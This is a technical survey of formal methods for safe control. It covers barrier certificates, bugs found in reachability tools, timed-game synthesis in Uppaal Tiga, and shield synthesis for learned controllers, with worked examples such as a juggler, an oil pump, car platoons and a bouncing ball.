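Training can also produce a controller together with its certificate. Certificate rules for random systems suit a ball with random β better than worst-case reasoning does. If B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never increases on average, then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the start. A start value of 0.01 would prove a failure probability of at most 1% for all time, without any simulated runs.

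Abate contrasts certificates with *abstractions*, which replace the continuous system with a finite graph and search it. Abstraction is automatic, but the graph grows rapidly with the number of variables. Certificates don't need a graph, but finding the certificate function is difficult.

### When a tool's proof is wrong

These guarantees all assume that the tool is correct. Qian and Platzer tested this for three reachability tools that use Taylor models. They extracted the polynomials and error intervals from each run and had a separate program check every step. The program is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and has been proved to accept only correct enclosures.

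All eight runs of Ariadne passed. All nine runs of Flow\* and JuliaReach failed, eight of them at the very first step, where the integrated error did not fit inside the guessed interval. A failed check doesn't show that the computed sets were wrong, since they might contain the true solutions anyway. But the failures led Qian and Platzer to bugs that do produce wrong results, and they demonstrated this with x' = x²:

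- Flow\* reported "SAFE" for a limit that one trajectory exceeds by about 5 × 10⁻⁸.
- For a start at x = 1, the solver used in JuliaReach gave an upper bound at time 1/8 that is 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ below the true value, 8/7.

Errors this small would rarely matter to an engineer who leaves a margin of a millimetre, but these examples cover only a handful of steps and don't show how large the error can become after thousands. JuliaReach's very short times on the Laub–Loomis model and the coupled oscillators call for caution, because its runs on both kinds of system were among those that failed. The tests did not include CORA or DynIbex.

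The competition's checks would not have revealed the bugs. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, confirmed that the results of JuliaReach and other tools are repeatable, but a program with a bug can produce the same wrong result every time. Comparing the computed set with simulated trajectories catches large errors, but finding errors in the seventh decimal place requires an exact solution or a formal check.

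Checking the enclosures is slow but feasible. The Lean program took 16 s to check an oscillator run of 372 steps and half an hour to check the longest run, of 134,888 steps. KeYmaera X can check the same certificates with a smaller trusted core, but it took about eight minutes for the first ten steps of the chemical reaction, and its proofs also rely on the external arithmetic solvers. PRoTECT's certificate for the coupled oscillators satisfies the conditions only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, and Geretti and colleagues mention numerical instability. The final polynomial would need an exact check before the result could be called a proof.

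### Choosing between the two

| | Reachable sets | Deductive proof |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | High for linear systems; nonlinear ones often need tuning | High for small examples; harder ones need an invariant or a script |
| Time horizon | Usually limited | Unlimited |
| Initial states and parameters | Numerical ranges | Can be symbolic, such as any height H |
| Dimension | Up to 125,000 variables (linear) or a few dozen (nonlinear) | Usually a handful |
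| Expertise | Set types, step sizes, splitting | Logic, and an idea of why the system is safe |
| After a failure | A picture of where the set touches the unsafe states | A formula that remains to be proved |

Reachable sets computed up to a time limit can sometimes prove a property for all time. In a benchmark with three lorries in a convoy, CORA enlarged the reachable set at 50 s by 1% and showed that the system later returns to this enlarged set. The tool has then already covered all later behaviour, so the minimum distance holds for all time. The computation took 162 s. This method works for systems that settle.

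A reachability tool is usually a good place to start with a new model, because a plot of the sets quickly exposes modelling mistakes and shows where the margin is small. If the sets grow too large, it may help to look for a conserved or decreasing quantity such as energy. The two methods also combine well. A tool given the bound E ≤ 98.1 can remove every state that violates it from the ball's boxes after each step, which lowers the bound on the second landing speed from 17.2 m/s to 14.01 m/s.

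## Synthesising a safe controller as a timed game

An exhaustive check and a reachable-set computation both need a finished controller, and if the result is negative, someone has to change the controller and run the check again. In synthesis, the modeller instead describes everything the controller could do and everything that might happen to it, and the program works out which of the controller's choices are safe. Tiga, Uppaal's engine for timed games, does this for models with clocks.

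### A juggler and a mosquito

*An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers* (Cassez, Larsen and colleagues) uses the example of a juggler who keeps two plates spinning on sticks. At the start, both plates are stable for 5 seconds. The juggler can spin only one plate at a time, for at least 1 second. A spin of up to 2 seconds keeps the plate stable for the next 3 seconds, and a longer spin keeps it stable for the next 5. Whenever a mosquito lands on a plate, it reduces that plate's stable time by 1 second, but it then stays away from both plates for at least D seconds.

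In the model, the juggler's edges for starting and stopping a spin are controllable, so they are solid. The mosquito's landings are dashed, and so is the edge to the location `Crashed`, which becomes available when a plate's stable time runs out. The environment doesn't have to take that edge, but a safe strategy cannot rely on luck. The query is

`control: A[] not (Plate1.Crashed or Plate2.Crashed)`

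With D = 2, Uppaal finds a strategy. One that can also be found by hand is to spin the plates alternately for 1 second each. The waiting plate has 3 seconds of stable time, and the mosquito can land on it at most once during the wait. This leaves 2 seconds, which is more than enough for the 1-second wait. With D = 1, the mosquito can land at both the beginning and the end of the same wait. This leaves 1 second of stable time, which runs out just as the juggler is about to spin the plate. *UPPAAL-Tiga* (Behrmann, Cougnard and colleagues, 2007) states that the opponent has priority, so the plate can crash first. Uppaal reports that no strategy exists for D = 1, so longer spins don't help either.

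### Finding the safe states by elimination

The algorithm is easiest to understand without clocks. In each round, the controller proposes an action, and the environment either lets it happen or makes its own move instead. A location is a *controllable predecessor* of a set T if the controller has an action there that leads into T, and every move the environment could make instead also leads into T. The set of all such locations is CPre(T).

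For a safety property with permitted set S, the computation starts with all of S and repeatedly removes the locations from which the controller cannot guarantee to stay inside for one more round:

$$W_0 = S, \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i \cap \mathrm{CPre}(W_i).$$

With finitely many locations, states must eventually stop dropping out. The remaining states form the *winning region*, which contains every state from which the controller can stay safe for ever.

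Cassez and colleagues work through a game with four locations, L0 to L3. In L0 the environment can move to L1 at any time. In L2 action a leads to L3 and action b leads to L0. If L1 and L3 are both forbidden, the controller loses from L0 because the environment can move to L1. It then also loses from L2, where its only actions lead to L3 and L0, so it cannot win from any location. If only L3 is forbidden, the controller can win from every other location by avoiding action b in L1 and action a in L2.

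With clocks, the controller proposes a delay as well as an action. The invariant must hold throughout the delay, and every environment edge that becomes available by the end of the delay must lead into T. The sets are now infinite, but unions of zones can represent them.

### How Tiga searches

*Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games* (Cassez, David and colleagues) presents an algorithm that combines forward and backward search. Searching only backwards from the permitted set spends time on states that no run reaches, while an ordinary forward search is too coarse for a game because a zone may contain both winning and losing clock values. The algorithm explores zones forwards, as in a normal Uppaal check, and stores with each zone the part found so far to be winning. Whenever that part grows, the algorithm re-examines the zones that lead there.

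The paper's example is a game in which the controller wants to reach a goal. There is one clock, x, which starts at 0.

- From location 1, the controller can move to location 2 while x ≤ 1.
- From location 2, it can move to the goal once x ≥ 2.
- While x < 1, the environment can divert it from either location to location 3. A diversion from location 1 also resets x.
- If the controller is still in location 1 when x > 1, the environment can send it to a dead end.
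- From location 3 the controller can go to location 4, and from there back to location 2 while x ≤ 1.

The forward search first reaches the goal through location 2. Working backwards, the algorithm marks location 2 as winning for x ≥ 1, where the environment can no longer interfere. Location 1 is winning only for x = 1 so far, because an earlier diversion leads to location 3, whose status is still unknown. The search then explores locations 3 and 4 and finds that the controller can wait in location 4 until x = 1 and return safely to location 2. The diversion is therefore harmless, and location 1 becomes winning for all x ≤ 1, which includes the start. The search can stop after ten steps, with some edges still unexplored.

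The backward step for a set X of winning states is

$$\pi(X) = \mathrm{Pred}_t\big(X \cup \mathrm{cPred}(X),\; \mathrm{uPred}(\overline{X})\big).$$

Here cPred(X) contains the states with a controllable edge into X, and uPred(X̄) contains those in which the environment can leave X. Pred_t(A, B) is the set of states from which waiting leads into A without passing through B. Avoiding B makes games need more computation than ordinary checks, because removing one zone from another usually leaves several pieces. The tool therefore has to handle unions of zones where a normal search handles a single matrix.

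For a safety property, the algorithm swaps the roles of the controller and the environment. It finds the states from which the environment can force a violation, and all other states are safe.

Cassez and colleagues tested a prototype on a production cell, in which a two-armed robot moves metal plates into and out of a press. The fastest version needed 12 seconds to find a strategy with six plates and 124 seconds with seven. Showing that no strategy existed took longer, over an hour for seven plates. Behrmann and colleagues report that by 2007 the integrated tool was more than 1,000 times faster on large examples.

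### Why the answer to a safety game is a shield

Once the winning region is known, a safe controller only has to stay in it. The most permissive strategy allows exactly the actions and waits that cannot lead out of the region. Uppaal's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* describes it as the union of all strategies that satisfy the property.

This union is safe because every permitted action keeps the system in the winning region, whatever rule picked the action. A shield can therefore let a learned controller choose freely from the permitted set. The same construction fails for goals that the controller must reach, because a controller that alternates between actions from different winning strategies may loop forever without reaching the goal. Uppaal therefore returns a single action per state for such queries.

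The union also contains every safe strategy that does nothing useful. If a machine is safe when switched off, the shield allows it to stay off, so the controller under the shield is responsible for making progress.

### Reading "no strategy"

If Uppaal finds no strategy, then the environment has one that forces a violation in the model from the given starting state. Tiga can output this counter-strategy and let the user play against it, which is usually the quickest way to see what went wrong. There are several possible explanations:

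- The modelled environment can do more than the real one. A mosquito with no limit on its landings defeats every juggler.
- The controller lacks an option that it has in reality, or one of its edges is dashed by mistake.
- The starting state is already lost, but others are not.
- The requirement really is impossible for this plant, and the plant has to change.

Varying one constant often separates these cases. The juggler wins with D = 2 and loses with D = 1, so the controller relies on an assumption about how long the mosquito stays away. Whether real mosquitoes stay away for 2 seconds has to be measured. If the assumption is added just to obtain a strategy, the resulting proof may not apply to real mosquitoes.

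A positive answer also calls for some caution. The strategy may use any part of the model's state, including environment clocks that no sensor can read. In 2007, Tiga could also return strategies that win by acting infinitely often in a finite time. The juggler can't do this, because every spin takes at least a second. Uppaal's page on Tiga also warns that the extrapolation option `-n 4` gives wrong results and that the graphical interface occasionally departs from the strategy.

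### The oil pump

The German company Hydac supplied a problem that, in its original form, Tiga cannot solve. A machine draws oil from a pressurised tank in a 20-second cycle, and a pump refills the tank at 2.2 l/s. Demand is zero for half of the cycle and peaks at 2.5 l/s for 2 seconds, so the pump must build up a reserve beforehand. Each rate of demand can be off by 0.1 l/s. The pump must wait at least 2 seconds between switches. The tank must always hold between 4.9 and 25.1 litres, and the level should be as low as possible within these limits because high pressure wastes energy and wears out the machine.

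*Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers* (Cassez, Jessen and colleagues, 2009) splits the work between three tools, each with its own model.

#### Synthesis in Tiga

The game covers a single cycle. Time advances in steps of a second or half a second, the oil volume is a multiple of 0.1 litres, and the pump may start at most twice. The controller measures the volume only at the beginning of the cycle, so the game tracks the volume without noise and counts a state as lost if the noise accumulated so far could take the real volume outside 5 to 25 litres.

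To get from one cycle to any number, the researchers looked for an interval of starting volumes from any of which the controller can end the cycle inside the same interval, at least a margin m from its edges. The next cycle then starts under the same conditions. For each starting volume, Tiga also searched for the strategy with the smallest accumulated volume, by repeating the query with different bounds.

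With half-second steps and a margin of 0.4 litres, the best interval was 5.1 to 8.9 litres. The controller consists of 14 fixed schedules for switching the pump. The measured volume determines which schedule applies, which leaves no choice open, so the controller is not a shield.

#### Verification in PHAVer

Using whole numbers changes the options of both players. *Timed Controller Synthesis* explains that the game is therefore neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation of the real system, so a win in it proves nothing about the pump. The second tool, PHAVer, is therefore necessary. Its model treats time and volume as continuous, and allows the volume sensor to be off by 0.06 litres and each switch by 0.01 seconds.

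All 14 schedules passed. The volume stayed between 4.97 and 11.85 litres, and every cycle ended between 5.34 and 8.70 litres, well inside the interval. In eight schedules the level could fall slightly below 5 litres, the lower limit used in the game, and the controller is safe only because the researchers had set that limit 0.1 litres above the true one.

The proof also doesn't cover the initial state. According to the problem description, the tank starts with 10 litres, which is outside the interval for this controller, so something else has to lower the level first.

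#### Simulation in Simulink

PHAVer gives worst cases, so the researchers used Simulink to estimate typical performance. They simulated ten cycles with uniformly distributed noise, starting at 8.3 litres:

| Controller | Mean volume in simulation | Safety according to PHAVer |
|---|---|---|
| Pump switches at two fixed levels | 13.45 l | Proved |
| Hydac's own controller | 11.16 l | Full program too complex; a simplified version can fail after four cycles |
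| Synthesised, half-second steps, margin 0.4 l | 7.64 l | Proved |
| Synthesised, half-second steps, margin 0.1 l | 7.44 l | No result published |

The paper's headline figures, improvements of 33% over Hydac's controller and 45% over the fixed levels, come from the last row. For the controller with the published proof, the improvements are only slightly smaller, at about 32% and 43%. The simulation of Hydac's controller showed no violation.

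The simplification also reduced performance somewhat. "Optimal" here means the best among schedules with half-second steps, two pump starts and one measurement per cycle. Going from one-second to half-second steps lowered the guaranteed mean volume from 8.45 to 8.05 litres, and finer steps might lower it further.

### Where shields came from

Unlike the oil-pump controller, which replaces the previous controller, a shield leaves the existing controller in place and corrects it. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea for digital hardware. A design may be too large to verify, but often only a few of its requirements are critical. The shield is placed after the design, reads its inputs and outputs, and changes an output only if necessary to meet those requirements. Since the synthesis uses only the critical requirements, the size of the design doesn't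 matter.

One example is the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never both be green, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and there must be a red phase before green switches from one road to the other. When a faulty controller switches green straight from the farm road to the highway, the shield turns both lights red for one step. Keeping the farm road green would also have been safe, but it would have forced a second correction in the next step.

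This illustrates *k-stabilisation*, in which the shield may deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps after a violation. If a second violation occurs in that time, the shield switches to a fail-safe mode, which still enforces the requirements but no longer minimises corrections. After a correction, the design's state is uncertain, so the shield tracks every state that a permitted output would have led to and drops those that later outputs contradict.

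This bookkeeping makes synthesis exponential in the size of the requirements. Synthesising shields for nine combinations of requirements on a bus controller took between 0.1 and 242 seconds in six cases and reached the one-hour limit in the other three.

Alshiekh, Bloem and others introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. A shield can be active while the controller is still learning by trial and error, when mistakes are most common.

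The original shields work with true-or-false signals, which causes a different problem in physical systems. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an engine whose air-fuel ratio has a relative error μ. If |μ| < 0.2 and |μ| < 0.02 are separate Boolean signals, a shield may make the first false and the second true, which no value of μ satisfies. The paper's method computes such impossible combinations beforehand and excludes them from the game. At run time, a solver picks numerical values, preferably close to recent ones to keep the signal smooth. Corrections took less than half a millisecond.

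In the engine example, the shield changes the value of μ that other components receive but does not change the mixture in the engine. A shield for continuous dynamics must include a model of how the plant reacts, because it has to enforce limits on the physical quantity itself.

### Timed shields

Timing requirements need another extension, because a controller can also violate them by doing nothing. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) builds shields from timed automata and uses Tiga to solve the games. In its small example, a light must stay on for 1 to 5 time units after each switch-on and must blink at least once every 3 time units while it is off.

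#### Construction

The first step turns the requirement into a *monitor*, an automaton that follows the outputs and moves to an error location as soon as one comes too early, too late or in the wrong place. The next step depends on the shield's position.

A pre-shield gives the controller its permitted actions before it acts. The game consists of the monitor and an automaton that can produce any output at any time, and the query requires that the monitor never reach its error location. The most permissive strategy gives the set of permitted outputs for the current clock values. This set changes as time passes and usually includes waiting. At the last safe moment, waiting is no longer permitted and the controller must act.

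A post-shield sits behind the controller, and its game has two monitors, one for the controller's outputs and one for the shield's. A third automaton restricts what the shield may do:

- Before any fault, it can only copy the controller's output.
- After a fault, it can produce any output at any time.
- If any further delay would make a violation unavoidable, it may act on its own.

The last rule can cause unnecessary interventions. At the deadline, the shield cannot detect whether the controller is about to act, so it may step in even when the controller would have acted just in time.

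#### Recovery

After a fault, the shield should hand back control as soon as possible, but it cannot observe the controller's internal clocks. For example, a light controller that sends "off" at the wrong moment may or may not have also reset its clock. Bloem and colleagues therefore add *fault models*. Each contains two copies of the requirement, one for before the fault and one for after it, connected by one type of error, such as a wrong reset, a missing reset, two swapped clocks or a jump to the wrong location.

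The shield runs all the fault models in parallel and discards those that don't fit the outputs it observes. Recovery ends when the remaining models match the shield's own monitor in location and every clock value. A Tiga query can specify that recovery always ends eventually, or within a time T.

The guarantee holds only if there is at most one fault, the fault is temporary, and one of the fault models describes it. Covering all faults of a given kind can take exponentially many models. Some systems cannot have a recovering shield. For instance, if the controller never resets a certain clock, a fault that changes the clock's value can never be corrected. The basic post-shield still ensures safety in these cases, because it works for every controller.

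#### The platoon experiment

Bloem and colleagues tested post-shields without the recovery guarantee on a line of cars. The first car accelerates and brakes at random, and a learned controller drives the others. Each car can change its acceleration to −2, 0 or 2 m/s² once per time unit, and has a top speed of 20 m/s. The controller earns more reward the closer together the cars drive, but a gap of 5 m or less counts as a crash. Each run lasts up to 2,000 time units.

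| Cars | Crashes in 1,000 runs, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield after training only | Reward, shield during training and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

(The caption of the original table gives 10,000 runs, but the average run lengths fit only the 1,000 mentioned in the text.)

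No run with a shield crashed, as the construction guarantees for the model. The shield's effect on the reward varied widely with the number of cars. With four cars, it reduced the reward by more than a third and prevented crashes that occurred in 1.3% of runs without it. The shield has to keep enough distance for the worst case, in which the first car accelerates to full speed and then brakes to a standstill, although random driving almost never produces this. With two or ten cars, the shield increased the reward, at least partly because runs without it ended early in a crash. With six cars, none of the 1,000 runs without a shield crashed, which still allows a crash probability of up to 0.53% per run at 99% confidence.

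In all five cases, the controllers trained with the shield did 22% to 44% worse than those given it only after training. This is surprising, because Bloem and colleagues cite the 2018 work for the finding that removing unsafe actions can speed up learning considerably. They don't explain the difference, but they call for more experiments. The controllers for different numbers of cars had also learned quite different behaviour, so the table is weak evidence about shielded training in general.

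### Other kinds of game

A timed game treats the environment as an opponent that may make its worst moves, however unlikely they are. Tempest is an alternative when the probabilities are known and the system moves in discrete steps. It models the system as a game or decision process with finitely many states, and its shields can allow an action if the probability of staying safe over a given number of steps is high enough. For the platoon, such a shield could let the cars drive closer together at a small risk. The result is only as reliable as the probabilities used, and a risk that is negligible over ten steps can become significant over a million.

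Besides Coshy, Uppaal's development builds now include TATL-1, which extends timed games to several players. The colour of an edge shows which player controls it. According to Uppaal's documentation, the query `<< green >> [] safe` holds if the green player can keep the system safe against all the others, and `<< green, blue >> [] safe` holds if green and blue can do so together. In a platoon, comparing the results of the two queries would show whether a car can protect itself or needs the car behind it to cooperate.

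## Computing a shield for a hybrid system from a grid of states

Uppaal's engine for timed games represents sets of states as zones. Zones can only describe clocks, so the engine cannot compute a shield for the bouncing ball. A common alternative is to divide the continuous state space into boxes, treat each box as one position in a finite game, and solve that game by elimination. The resulting shield is proven if the finite game includes every move that the real system can make. Finding all those moves takes a lot of computation for a hybrid system. Uppaal Coshy and the 2023 prototype behind it estimate them by simulation instead, so the shields they produce are not proven.

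### The cell game

Brorholt and colleagues describe the plant as a *Euclidean Markov decision process*, which consists of

- a state space S, which is a closed and bounded part of k-dimensional space,
- a finite set A of actions,
- a function T that gives, for each state s and action a, a probability density T(s, a) over the next states.

"Next" means the next moment at which the controller can act. For the ball, a state is a height and a velocity, the actions are hitting and not hitting, and T describes the states the ball can be in 0.1 s later, including after a bounce. Safety depends only on which next states are possible, so the game uses T only to determine where the density is above zero.

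The modeller chooses a cell width for each variable. The cells are half-open boxes, so each state s lies in exactly one cell, written [s]. Let $\mathrm{Post}_a(C)$ be the set of all states that the plant can be in next if it starts anywhere in cell C and the controller takes action a. The action leads from C to a cell C′, written $C \xrightarrow{a} C'$, if this set overlaps C′:

$$\mathrm{Post}_a(C) \cap C' \neq \emptyset.$$

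In the resulting game, the controller sees only the current cell and picks an action. An opponent then picks any cell to which that action leads. The controller loses if the game reaches a cell that is not entirely inside the permitted set φ. The safe cells are the largest set $\mathcal{C}$ for which

$$\mathcal{C} = \{C \mid C \subseteq \varphi\} \cap \{C \mid \exists a\ \forall C' : C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in \mathcal{C}\}.$$

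The word "largest" is necessary because the empty set also satisfies the equation. A program finds this *greatest fixed point* by the same elimination as in a timed game, with cells in place of locations. The most permissive shield for the cells is then

$$\nu(C) = \{a \mid \forall C' : C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in \mathcal{C}\}.$$

The shield looks up the cell [s] that contains the plant's current state s and allows only the actions in ν([s]). A theorem in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) states that any run starting in a safe cell and taking only allowed actions stays inside φ forever.

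To prove this, let s be a state in a safe cell C, and let a be an allowed action. Any state the plant can reach next lies in some cell C′, and by definition a leads from C to C′. Since ν allows a only if all such cells are safe, C′ is safe. It therefore lies inside φ and has an allowed action, so the same argument applies to the next step.

The theorem covers only the moments at which the controller acts. Brorholt (2022) notes in *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* that the ball can pass through an unsafe cell between two decisions. This is harmless because a ball that has stopped is still in the location Stop at the next decision. If a pressure could exceed its limit and fall back within one control period, the model would similarly need a flag that stays set to record the violation.

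### A tank by hand

Suppose the level in a tank must stay in [1, 4). At each step the controller switches a pump on, which raises the level by 0.5 to 1.5, or off, which lowers it by 0.5 to 1.5.

With cells of width 1, three cells lie inside the permitted set: [1, 2), [2, 3) and [3, 4). From [2, 3), "on" leads to levels in [2.5, 4.5), so the tank may overflow, and "off" leads to [0.5, 2.5), so the level may fall too low. Neither action is safe, so the first round removes this cell. "Off" is unsafe from [1, 2), and "on" is unsafe from [3, 4). The other action leads to [1.5, 3.5) from either cell. This range overlaps the removed cell, so the second round removes both remaining cells and the shield is empty.

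With cells of width 0.5, every cell has a safe action:

| Cell | "On" leads to | "Off" leads to | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1.5) | [1.5, 3) | [−0.5, 1) | on |
| [1.5, 2) | [2, 3.5) | [0, 1.5) | on |
| [2, 2.5) | [2.5, 4) | [0.5, 2) | on |
| [2.5, 3) | [3, 4.5) | [1, 2.5) | off |
| [3, 3.5) | [3.5, 5) | [1.5, 3) | off |
| [3.5, 4) | [4, 5.5) | [2, 3.5) | off |

The tank is the same in both cases. At a level of 2.1 "on" is safe, and at 2.9 "off" is safe, but no single action is safe at both levels. In the coarse game, the controller chooses its action first, and the opponent can then choose the water level within the cell. In a real tank, the level is already fixed when the controller acts, so losing the cell game does not mean that the plant is uncontrollable.

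Smaller cells don't always help. With cells of width 0.4, starting from 1, the cell [2.2, 2.6) contains the level 2.5, at which the safe action changes. No single action is safe throughout this cell, so it is removed, which again empties the whole shield. This happens for every grid without a cell border at 2.5, however fine, because exactly one action is safe at each level. If the largest step were 1.4 instead of 1.5, both actions would be safe between 2.4 and 2.6, and any grid with cells of width 0.2 or less would work, as long as its borders include 1 and 4.

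The opponent's advantage also adds up with every step. Brorholt computes a shield for a walker who has to cover a distance of 1 before time 1. A fast step covers at least 0.13 and takes at most 0.09, so eight fast steps always suffice, with at least 0.28 time units to spare. But on a grid of width 0.05, the game rounds the distance down and the time up after every step. Each step counts as 0.10 of distance and 0.10 of time, so the walker arrives too late. A width of 0.02 is fine enough. Each step then counts as 0.12 of distance, and the walker arrives after nine steps, at time 0.92 at the latest.

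### Transitions from samples

Adding intervals gives the tank's transitions. If a program instead estimated them from simulations, and every simulated step happened to be exactly 1, "on" would lead from [2, 3) only to [3, 4), and "off" only to [1, 2). No cell would drop out of the coarse game, and the shield would allow both actions in [2, 3). This is wrong, because "on" can raise the level from 2.9 to 4.4. If levels within the cell and step sizes are uniformly distributed, one in eight actions taken there leads out of the permitted range. Simulating the smallest and largest steps from both ends of each cell would correct the error, but halving the cells would not, since the same error would occur in the finer game.

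Brorholt turned to simulation after trying to compute the ball's transitions exactly. The formula for the cells the ball can reach was manageable in free flight, but once a bounce was possible it was too complex to simplify by hand, and the algebra program Maple produced intermediate results hundreds of lines long. According to Brorholt and colleagues, a computer can in principle always decide such a formula for the ball, because the ball's motion is polynomial, but the time required may grow doubly exponentially. For dynamics with trigonometric functions, the problem is undecidable.

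Their alternative is the "barbaric method", a name they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler. For each cell C and action a, the program does the following:

1. Place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, which makes nᵏ points in k dimensions.
2. Apply the action to each point and simulate one control period.
3. Record the cell in which each simulation ends.

The program can treat a random quantity as another dimension and sample it evenly too, or it can use the worst value if the modeller knows it. For the ball, Brorholt used the bounce that preserves the least energy. This is plausibly the worst case, but that is not strictly proven, because the player acts only every 0.1 s. A ball that keeps more energy might pass 4 m just after the player's turn to act and lose almost 1 m/s before the player can hit it.

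If the simulator is accurate, every transition found this way is real, but some may be missing, so the sampled transitions under-approximate the true ones. Missing transitions leave the opponent fewer moves, so unsafe cells can count as safe and the shield can be too permissive, but never too strict. The theorem no longer applies, because its proof requires the game to include every cell that the plant can reach.

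Sampling can still reliably show that a grid is too coarse. If the sampled game has no safe action at the start, neither does the exact game on the same grid, because the exact game can only add moves for the opponent. Taking more samples therefore will not help.

### Tests on the ball

Brorholt and colleagues first measured how many transitions the samples miss. They drew 100 million random states, each with a random action, and checked whether the ball ended in a cell that the sampled game had listed. For cells up to 1 wide, three points per dimension gave an accuracy above 99%.

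This figure is for a single step, and a run of 120 s has 1,200 steps. At exactly 99%, about 12 steps in each run would lead to a cell that the game does not list as a possible successor. Most such misses do no harm. In free flight, a square cell maps to a slightly slanted parallelogram, and the samples may miss a neighbouring cell that only a thin corner of the parallelogram touches. That neighbour usually has the same status as the cells the samples found. A miss matters only near the border of the safe region, so average accuracy is a poor measure of safety.

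The researchers therefore also tested the shields directly. For each one, they let a player choose at random among the allowed actions for a million runs. For comparison, they computed the transitions with JuliaReach, which returns an over-approximation:

| Cell width | Transitions from | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
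| 0.02 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 16 points per dimension | 11 min 3 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 2 points per dimension | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 16 points per dimension | 56 min 32 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 s | 24 h 30 min | Start not safe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 s | 41 h 5 min | Shield safe by construction |

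At width 0.01, sampling with four points per dimension was about 130 times as fast as JuliaReach. At width 0.02, JuliaReach could not prove that any safe strategy exists. The two shields at width 0.01 largely agree, though JuliaReach's is slightly stricter. The comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from JuliaReach's over-approximation or from transitions that the samples missed. Calling JuliaReach's shield "safe by construction" assumes that JuliaReach is correct. Qian and Platzer later found errors in its solver for nonlinear equations, but the ball's equations are linear.

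Brorholt had compared shields computed from 16 and 256 points per cell on a grid of 520,000 cells of width 0.02. They differed in 88 cells, and the shield from 256 points was stricter. The extra transitions it accounts for are real, so the exact cell game forbids every action it forbids. The shield from 16 points therefore allows actions in some cells that the theorem rules out. Yet the million runs of 2023, which used the same cell width and 16 points per cell, contained no failure. Either the forbidden actions are harmless for the real ball, or the runs hardly ever reached those cells.

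The second explanation is quite possible with a random player. Brorholt and colleagues chose one because a learned player may already act safely and so not test the shield. But a random player tries to hit the ball at about half of all decisions, which probably keeps the ball's energy well above the levels at which the shield has to intervene. Brorholt's thesis includes a harder test, in which the player never hits the ball unless the shield forces it to. The shield forced about 69 hits per 120 s and kept the ball bouncing in every run, although there were only a few thousand runs.

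### When more samples change the verdict

The 2023 experiments also include a converter, a circuit that turns 10 V into 15 V. Its controller switches between storing energy in a coil and releasing it, and must keep the output within 0.5 V of the target. At cell width 0.05, the results seem to get worse as the computation becomes more careful:

| Cell width | Points per dimension | Computing time | Result |
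|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 41 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1 min 50 s | Start not safe |
| 0.05 | 4 | 3 min 30 s | Start not safe |
| 0.02 | 2 | 3 min 43 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 4 | 18 min 11 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | 4 | 1 h 19 min | No unsafe run |

With three points, the program found transitions that it had missed with two, and these were enough to lose the cell game from the start. The exact game at width 0.05 is therefore lost too. The shield from two points exists only because those transitions were missing, so no argument about cells can justify it.

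That shield still passed its test. This is possible because the opponent in the cell game can move the circuit's state to any point in the current cell, which the real circuit cannot do. The shield may well be safe in practice, but the test is the only evidence for that.

A user who had tried only two points would have seen a quick computation and a successful test. Repeating the synthesis with more points is therefore worthwhile even after the test succeeds. If the start is then no longer safe, the right response is to use a finer grid, as the researchers did, rather than return to fewer points. For the oil pump, two points already showed that width 0.2 was too coarse. Width 0.1 worked, but the computation with four points took almost five and a half hours.

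### What a million runs allow

With no failures in a million runs, the bound for clean runs gives a failure probability of at most 5.3 in a million per run, at 99% confidence. A one-sided interval, which puts the whole 1% on one side, gives 4.6 in a million. In both cases, the probability of a safe run is at least 99.9995% after rounding. Brorholt and colleagues report this figure for the converter, the oil pump and a cruise control.

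For the ball, they report a safety probability of at least 99.9999%, or at most one failure in a million runs. A million runs without a failure do not support this, because if the failure probability were exactly one in a million, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no failure. A bound this tight would need about 5.3 million runs without a failure, or 4.6 million for a one-sided interval. The difference has no practical consequence here, but a reader comparing the tables could wrongly conclude that the ball's shield is five times as safe as the others.

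The correct bound still allows for one lost ball every 262 days of continuous play, if each 120 s run starts afresh. It also applies only to the random player. Training a controller under the shield to use fewer hits favours keeping the ball's energy as low as the shield permits, so the trained controller may visit the doubtful cells far more often. Each new controller therefore needs its own test. Brorholt and colleagues have published the code for repeating the experiments, the longest of which takes about 80 hours.

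### Keeping the theorem

The theorem still holds if the game contains transitions that the plant cannot make, as long as it contains all those that the plant can make. *CSymPlan* (2026), which applies cell games to robot arms with many joints, states this as a condition on the finite model. For every state in a cell and every action, the model's successors must include the cells of all possible successors. Every action in the model must also be available in the real system. A controller that wins the game is then safe in the real system.

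The main argument for a sound over-approximation is that one computation gives a proven shield for every learned controller, including versions not yet trained. A shield computed without one has to be tested again for each controller, and a test can miss a failure that is rare in simulation but common in operation.

A common objection to sound methods is that they don't scale, and the ball example supports it. The ball has only two state variables and linear equations, yet JuliaReach needed 41 hours. The grid's 3.6 million cells and two actions require about 7.2 million reachability queries, at 0.02 s each. Over-approximation also makes the shield more conservative than the grid alone does, and a shield too conservative to allow any action is useless.

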